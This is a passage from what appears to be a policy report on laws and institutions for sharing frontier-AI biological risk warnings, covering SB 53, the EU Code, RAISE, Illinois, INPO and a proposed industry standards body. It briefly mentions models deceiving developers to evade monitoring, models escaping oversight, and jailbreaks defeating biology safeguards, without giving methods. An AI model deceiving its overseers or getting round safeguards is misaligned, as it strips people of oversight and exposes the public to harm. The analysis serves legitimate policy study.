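Other obstacles to sharing may matter more than antitrust law. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) describes the government's response to Fable 5 as a "pickup game" without standard processes, and argues that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities will remain classified. An antitrust exemption would not give a biosecurity team at Anthropic access to that intelligence. It also would not reassure a developer that fears a regulator will shut down its model, or one that doesn't want its rivals to know its classifier failed.

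Cybersecurity gives the bill some support, since businesses that have had legal protection for a decade plainly value it. But the industry groups lobbying to renew the 2015 act have an interest in keeping it. Their appeal, as reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026), concerns liability for sharing data with federal agencies, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals would stop warning one another.

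Even if the bill passed, outsiders could not tell whether sharing had increased, because the Forum publishes no count of biological reports and the bill would not require one. Congress could easily fix this by asking companies that use the exemption to report a yearly total to the Justice Department in confidence.

### No new guidance by December

Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, has invited companies to bring their concrete concerns to the department. By early December, neither the department nor the FTC appeared to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation since October, and the department did not appear to have published a business review letter on the subject. A company may have requested one privately, since the department normally publishes a request only when it replies.

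In the Chamber's survey, one expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance that is no longer useful. Companies may see this flexibility as a drawback, particularly after the department withdrew a 1987 letter in August. Another expert wanted the department to answer requests promptly, and a third doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

The Forum could still take up Woodward's invitation with a request limited to biological jailbreaks and capability reports, excluding agreed delays. It has already published the categories of information and the permitted uses, so it could describe the exchange without revealing much more. A favourable letter would reassure the lawyers at six companies without action by Congress. A refusal would be the first concrete public evidence that antitrust law hinders biological warnings, and would give the senators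 a much stronger argument for their bill.

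## What reporting laws require companies to tell governments

The Banks–Schiff bill would let companies exchange biological warnings without telling any government. Other laws require frontier AI developers to report some things to public authorities. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three require companies to report a disaster, but they require much less reporting of dangers that a company finds before anyone is hurt.

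### When California requires a report

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four events:

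- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

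Biological misuse would normally count as an incident only if a catastrophic risk materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed acts, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

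It is unclear how much harm makes a biological attack reportable. Suppose someone uses a chatbot's advice to make a toxin and poisons eight people. A prosecutor could argue that the risk materialised when the model helped make a weapon, so any resulting harm counts. The company's lawyer could reply that the law defines the risk as one involving more than 50 casualties, and that the advice was already in published papers.

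Deception by a model is the only event on the list that a company must report even if nobody is harmed. The legislature did not require the same early warning when a person defeats a model's biology safeguards.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state attorney general can seek.

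### What California keeps confidential

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries can cover models the public doesn't know about, because companies often use a model themselves before they sell it.

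Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law because the California Legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list other AI developers as recipients. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for incidents, but not for the summaries.

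The public mostly has to rely on what the companies publish. A large developer must post a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. This summary can be part of a system card.

SB 53 lets companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than unexplained redactions, but no agency is responsible for checking the explanations. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

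### Employees who want to warn the state

An employee can sometimes report a danger that the company has no duty to report. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They are protected even if nobody has been harmed, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

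Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California legislators had been considering this problem since at least 2024. In its analysis of an earlier bill, SB 1047, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees who complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

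SB 53's whistleblower protection is poorly suited to confidential sharing between companies. It protects employees who report dangers from their own employer's activities. If a Google engineer learned through the Forum that an unreleased Anthropic model gives dangerous advice about viruses, SB 53 would not protect her for reporting that. It also doesn't cover the Forum's own staff, who may see warnings from several companies but don't work for a frontier developer, or an outside virologist who signed a bug bounty's non-disclosure agreement. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a dangerous capability may not violate any law.

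### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to do this. Companies can comply in other ways, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the act. Meta, a member of the Forum, declined to sign the Code in July 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

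Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report describes the risks the company identified, its analysis of them and the measures it took. The AI Office can therefore ask questions about the report before customers use the model. California's office receives only summaries about internal use.

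The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so the poisoning of eight people would count. A company must also report when its model has caused, or is reasonably suspected to have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025). The deadlines run from two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

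The act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and lets them remove sensitive passages. The public could therefore see less in Europe than in California, even though the European regulator sees more.

### New York and Illinois

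The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a critical safety incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. Large developers will also send confidential summaries about internal use every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to. As in California, the public cannot obtain the reports or the summaries.

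The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed those protections, along with mandatory outside audits, before the bill became law. The new office has broad power to write rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could require companies to report near misses without passing another law.

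Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of an incident and also has a 72-hour deadline, but companies must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law also requires whistleblower protections, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

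From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the rules on frameworks, risk summaries and public statements. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may ban copying or require reading on its premises. The company publishes the audit report with redactions. The attorney general can ask to see the report, but the company can still redact it, so the private auditor may learn things that the state does not.

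### A model passes a biology threshold

If a large developer tests an unreleased model and concludes that it could significantly help novices make a known virus, this is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 because nobody has been harmed, so the 15-day reporting deadline does not apply.

California might receive the result in a quarterly summary, but only if the company treats it as part of an assessment of internal use. Such an assessment covers risks inside the company, such as an employee misusing the model or the model escaping oversight. A company could reasonably decide that the biological danger comes from future customers and leave the result out. If it did include the result, the state might receive it three months later, without the scores.

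The public would learn about the result when the company released the model, because the release summary must cover assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. This duty applies even if the company releases the model only to selected customers, since SB 53 counts any release to a third party for use. Sending the model to an evaluator such as SecureBio does not count. If the company never released the model, the public might never learn about the result.

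In Europe, the AI Office would receive the company's analysis in the Model Report before the model went on sale. This is the clearest duty in these laws to tell a government about a dangerous capability, but it would not apply if the company never put the model on the European market. New York and Illinois would treat the result much as California does, except that Illinois auditors could later check whether the company had followed its own framework.

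### A jailbreak found before anyone is harmed

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets past the biology safeguards of a model already on sale, and the company has no evidence that anyone has misused it. SB 53 does not require a report, because there has been no harm and the model has not deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

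The law could still affect what the company does after it learns of the jailbreak. The company would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if it kept advertising the safeguards as reliable. It must also follow its own published framework, which may include promises to repair such flaws. But neither rule requires the company to tell the state, and a whistleblower may be the only way for the attorney general to find out.

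A European company would not have to file an incident report either, unless it reasonably suspected that the jailbreak had contributed to harm. But the Code also calls on signatories to update a Model Report when new facts seriously undermine their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A jailbreak that defeated the main safeguard could meet that test, while one that the company fixed the next day probably would not. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also wants providers to keep track of early signs of an incident, because such evidence is easily lost, so the company should have a record of the jailbreak if someone is later harmed.

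| Law | Biology threshold passed in internal tests | Biology jailbreak found before harm | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services if the company links the result to internal use | No report | A summary of the test results on release; nothing about the jailbreak |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report to the AI Office before the model goes on sale | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report | At most an edited summary |
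| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No report, unless the office adds a rule | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California, to the emergency management agency | No report | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |

These laws may reveal little. For example, SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant would help evade DNA order screening. When OpenAI released the model, SB 53 required it to summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, but probably not to describe a fault in a variant it had abandoned. The public learned the details because SecureBio published them. California law would not have required a report of Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 either, since nobody is known to have been harmed.

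### Should sharing a warning trigger a report?

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep the exchange among companies separate from these legal duties. In its May 2026 brief, it argued that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements, and that near misses and other early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels. If the law required companies to report every worrying sign, regulators would receive so many reports that they might overlook the serious ones. Companies would also interpret a vague rule differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

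This argument has some merit, because an agency that received every biology jailbreak would need specialists to decide which mattered, and they would have no published severity scale to use. The Forum also warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause.

The objection is that a company could then warn its rivals about a danger to the public without telling the regulators responsible for public safety. Under California's law, Anthropic could send a working biology jailbreak to five competitors and never report it to the state. It could also warn them in January that an unreleased model had passed a biology threshold, while the state would not receive a summary until April, and that summary might not mention it.

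The laws do not create the problem the Forum fears, because a developer's duty under SB 53 depends on an incident involving one of its own models, not on whether it has told anyone else. If Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak, neither company has to report it. An exchange could start the reporting period if Google told Anthropic that someone had used Claude in an attack that killed 60 people, because Anthropic would then have discovered an incident. It is hard to see why a company should be able to keep such an incident from the state.

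The laws already meet most of the Forum's other requests. They define incidents by concrete events, and all three states let a developer file a short report and amend it later. The European rules also allow an early report followed by updates. The Forum's argument is therefore better as a warning about future laws than as a criticism of current laws.

The objection describes the law correctly, but the Forum's channel doesn't cause the gap. A company that found the same jailbreak and told nobody would also have no duty to report it. Legislators could close the gap by requiring companies to report serious biological findings whether or not they had shared them. Companies would then gain no legal advantage by withholding findings from their rivals, which would answer most of the Forum's concern. Some of it would remain, because a message to five competitors is good evidence of what a company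 knew and when, so a company that planned to ignore the duty would avoid writing one.

A voluntary channel can also include the government. The Forum's brief cites aviation as a source of lessons, and American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential programme run by NASA since the 1970s. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. AI developers could have a similar programme for biological near misses.

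California's law gives companies little reason to report threats voluntarily. Its public records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, summaries about internal use, and reports from whistleblowers. A voluntary report of a jailbreak that had harmed nobody would not clearly fit any of these, although other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might protect part of it. A company could therefore have less certain protection from disclosure for a voluntary warning than for a report of a critical safety incident. Extending the exemption to voluntary reports would be a simple fix that adds to nobody's duties.

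### What companies have promised to tell governments

Before the state laws took effect, governments depended mostly on companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute reviewed these in November 2025 and found two to inform governments about dangerous models. In its policy at the time, Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 safety level. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

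Anthropic's promise was firmer than Google's and would have covered a model that passed a biology threshold, but not a jailbreak. Google's wording could cover a jailbreak until the flaw was fixed. However, Google would decide whether the risk was unmitigated, and a company that trusts its safeguards will usually conclude that the risk is mitigated. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the promise the institute quoted may no longer apply in that form.

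Developers' arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may also give the US government information that the public never sees. In China, Z.ai told the institute in a survey that it had contacts and a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for biological and other risks. The institute does not report whether Z.ai has used the protocol.

No authority is publicly known to receive the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum share with each other. In slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 May 2026, the Forum wrote that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its brief of the same week described sharing with governments as something to explore. A member could still pass on its own findings, and may have done so privately. The Forum does not train models, so none of these laws requires it to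 report the warnings members share through it, even if several companies describe the same biological danger.

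## Private oversight in nuclear power and in the AI companies' plans

American nuclear operators, whose industry the Forum cites as a model, have exchanged confidential safety findings for more than forty years. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, can read much of what INPO finds. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a private standards body that would start without a regulator's backing.

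### How INPO presses its members

A presidential commission on the accident concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. The utilities also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO still works on that premise.

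In 1991, INPO's teams visited each plant about once every 17 months and compared it with standards that were broader and stricter than the NRC's minimum. The utility must answer each criticism in writing, and the next team checks whether it kept its commitments. INPO also studies equipment failures and mistakes at individual plants and warns the others. In February 1990, for example, it warned members about relief valves with badly set nozzle rings, which could leak and disable a safety system. These warnings are the closest nuclear equivalent of the messages that Forum members send one another.

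INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, and relies instead on what GAO called peer pressure. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO rated plants and told the industry's chief executives at a closed yearly meeting who had done well or badly. INPO also manages the accreditation of training programmes, which can be put on probation or lose their accreditation. Its evaluations go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of replacement power, so a company that prices risk sees the bad evaluations. In 1991, the companies that insured plants against liability claims did not receive the evaluations.

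Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the utility's board, and the chief executive soon left. INPO's warnings had far more effect once the government had closed the plant.

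### What the regulator may see

The NRC did not always read INPO's evaluations. In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the agency had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports about it. The NRC replied that it did not need to read every report, since utilities had to tell it about serious problems anyway. But that August it ordered the inspectors it stations at each plant to read them all. The inspectors must compare INPO's findings with the NRC's own and make sure the utility has reported any significant safety problem. They may not keep the reports, copy them for colleagues or use them as the basis for regulatory action.

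The ban on keeping reports also helps INPO legally, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that a federal agency holds. The NRC evidently held some reports in the early years. An archive entry, NRC's *Further response to FOIA request* (2020), includes INPO's evaluations of the Hatch plant in Georgia and the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama from 1982 and 1983.

Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), NRC managers can also read evaluations at INPO's offices in Atlanta, and NRC staff can watch several evaluations a year if the plants agree. The NRC pursues INPO's findings only when they concern significant safety problems and it has no other reasonable way to do its job. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it when its duties require. According to *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen, 2010), a December 2010 revision changed only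 the name of an INPO product.

In practice, the NRC seems to have treated these rights as a fallback. Its staff could not give GAO an example of using an INPO evaluation to oversee a plant, and said their inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already.

GAO did find that the arrangement deprived the public of some information. The NRC issues public notices about hazards that may affect several plants, about 90 a year at the time. In about 12 cases over two years, including the relief valves, the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Every operator heard about the valve problem, but people who lived near the plants may not have known that the regulator considered it widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. The 2007 memorandum only partly meets that recommendation, because it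 still lets the NRC treat an INPO warning as one reason, though not the only one, to withhold a notice.

INPO defended its secrecy to GAO with arguments the Forum later made for its own channel. INPO said that if evaluations were public, utilities would be less candid, and a utility worried about its reputation would aim to satisfy the rules rather than exceed them. These arguments are convincing for evaluations, in which INPO faults plants that may have broken no rule, but less so for warnings about faulty equipment, because utilities already had to report such events to the NRC, which published the reports. INPO's secrecy therefore covered its analysis more than the underlying facts. AI developers keep no comparable public log of jailbreaks, so secrecy in the Forum's channel covers both the analysis and the facts.

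### The lawsuit over INPO's warnings

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group that Ralph Nader founded, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. The NRC had copies of these reports, though not of most INPO evaluations. It withheld the reports under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

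The dispute was over the meaning of "confidential". Since a 1974 case about national park concessions, the D.C. Circuit had treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The second test hardly suited INPO, which had no competitors. In March 1990 a trial judge ruled for the NRC on the first test, finding that the agency would do its job less well if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality. A panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled in April 1991, but the full court vacated that judgment and agreed to hear the case itself (*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1991).

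In 1992, the full court kept the older test for information that companies must give the government and created an easier one for information they volunteer. Volunteered commercial information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The group lost because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and customarily sent them only to members and others who accepted limits on passing them on.

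The group had warned that this would invite collusion, because an agency with the power to demand a report could agree to accept it voluntarily instead, leaving the public little chance of seeing it. The judges answered that the act does not oblige agencies to use their powers in whatever way gets the most information to the public. That may be a correct reading of the statute, but the risk of collusion remains. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented and would have kept the older test.

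The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through food stamps. The Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm because it found no basis for it in the statute's text. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy, but it left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Since 2019, therefore, a company that must hand over information can rely on much the same protection as one that volunteers it.

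Suppose Anthropic tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) about a biology jailbreak, and a journalist requests the report. Anthropic does not publish working jailbreaks, and sharing this one with five Forum members under a contract would probably not count as making it public, just as INPO's distribution to its members did not. If CAISI promised confidentiality, it could very likely refuse the request. A 2016 amendment would still require CAISI to foresee some harm from disclosure, but a prompt that extracts advice about a virus should easily meet that condition. Details that Anthropic had already published in a system card would lose their protection.

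These decisions settle much of Meserole's question to Congress about when volunteered information might become public, at least for federal agencies. State agencies follow their own records laws. The decisions also weaken an argument against mandatory reporting, because a federal law that required developers to report biological findings would not let any competitor obtain them by filing a records request. But an exemption from disclosure does not stop an agency from acting on what it reads, and Anthropic has had reason to fear such action since the government restricted Claude Fable 5.

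### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has no obvious reason to flatter a body that does part of his agency's work. However, he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, and INPO is part of his argument.

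The quantitative evidence is more limited. Camacho describes MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These measures of reliability are relevant to safety because an emergency shutdown tests a plant's safety systems, but improving them also saves the owner money. An INPO executive estimated that a simple shutdown costs about $10 million. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers have no similar plants outside it to compare.

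The accident also led the NRC to tighten its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and to put its own inspectors at the plants. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, a strong independent regulator and a shift towards risk-based rules, as well as INPO. Because a trade association has a strong incentive to credit self-regulation, its acknowledgement of the regulator's role is some evidence that the regulator mattered.

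Liability law gives operators another motive to care about safety at one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute, up to well over $100 million for each reactor it owns. A utility in Georgia therefore has a direct financial interest in how well a plant in Ohio trains its staff. That interest would exist without INPO, but INPO gives utilities a way to inspect one another's plants.

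INPO can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. According to GAO, an NRC team that examined management at the same plant in 1984 did not detect the potential for equipment failures that later disabled a cooling system. The NRC afterwards switched to inspections that began with the hardware. NRC staff described INPO's evaluations as similar to the earlier management inspections but more thorough.

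A private inspector can also lead the regulator to inspect less. In 1982 the NRC cut those management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. New reactor companies have been slow to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit, and a former NRC official said newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape. INPO says it has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, so some may still join.

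### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The AI companies based their plans on oversight in finance. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States.

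The three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Most known details of the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month.

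Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises that account. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set qualifications for independent auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting incidents and spell out what companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice. The planners had not agreed on whether it should test models itself. Some thought it should because they doubted that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

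Hassabis's proposal and the later plan differ most in the role of government. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. Asianet Newsable adds that the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus first. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

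Without that relationship, the body would lack what makes FINRA effective. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, so a broker who dislikes a ruling can't resign and keep trading. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and public governors outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board. The reports on the Standards Authority do not describe any enforcement powers.

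Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI advisers at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a more detailed case. It compares evaluators paid by the developers they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers paid for their own ratings. The article recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety specifications, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks would face the same danger.

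### What INPO has that an AI body would lack

| INPO's support | Position of the planned AI body |
|---|---|
| A regulator that licenses every plant and can close it | None planned at the start |
| Every operator is a member | Three companies are behind it, and nobody has to join |
| An insurer reads the evaluations | No such arrangement reported |
| Operators share the cost of a large accident by law | No equivalent law |
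| Members rarely compete for customers | Members compete directly |
| Plants run for decades and can be inspected repeatedly | Models change within months, and tests are still unsettled |
| Money and technical staff from the industry | Probably available in abundance |

Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity as local monopolies, so they could not win customers from another member whose plant had problems. Suppose an auditor approved by the Standards Authority finds, three weeks before Google is due to release a new Gemini model, that a simple jailbreak defeats its biology classifier. Google thinks the flaw is minor. OpenAI and Anthropic want it fixed before the release, but they would also gain customers from the delay, so Google could reasonably doubt their motives. If all three had agreed beforehand to enforce such delays,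 they would face the antitrust problem that the Banks–Schiff bill tries to solve. If a utility were in the same position, its peers would have little to gain from its embarrassment, and its regulator could read the report.

The AI companies share some of the utilities' fear. A biological attack that relied on one company's model would probably lead to strict laws for all of them. But customers might also move to whichever company looked safest, and fear of future laws unites companies less strongly than a bill that every nuclear operator would have to pay.

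FINRA publishes its penalties and lets investors look up a broker's record, while INPO tells the public almost nothing about individual plants. For biology, a mixture is probably better. An AI body could keep jailbreaks as private as INPO keeps its evaluations, and publish failed audits the way FINRA publishes its penalties.

By early December 2026 the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules, and the latest reports of progress dated from September. California could still create a regulator. On 18 November the state published a report, commissioned by its governor, that called for mandatory safety standards, independent monitors inside AI companies and the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would start working with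 the legislature on the recommendations in January. If they became law, a private AI body could be backed by an authority that could stop a dangerous model, as the NRC can close a plant, though that authority would belong to a single state.
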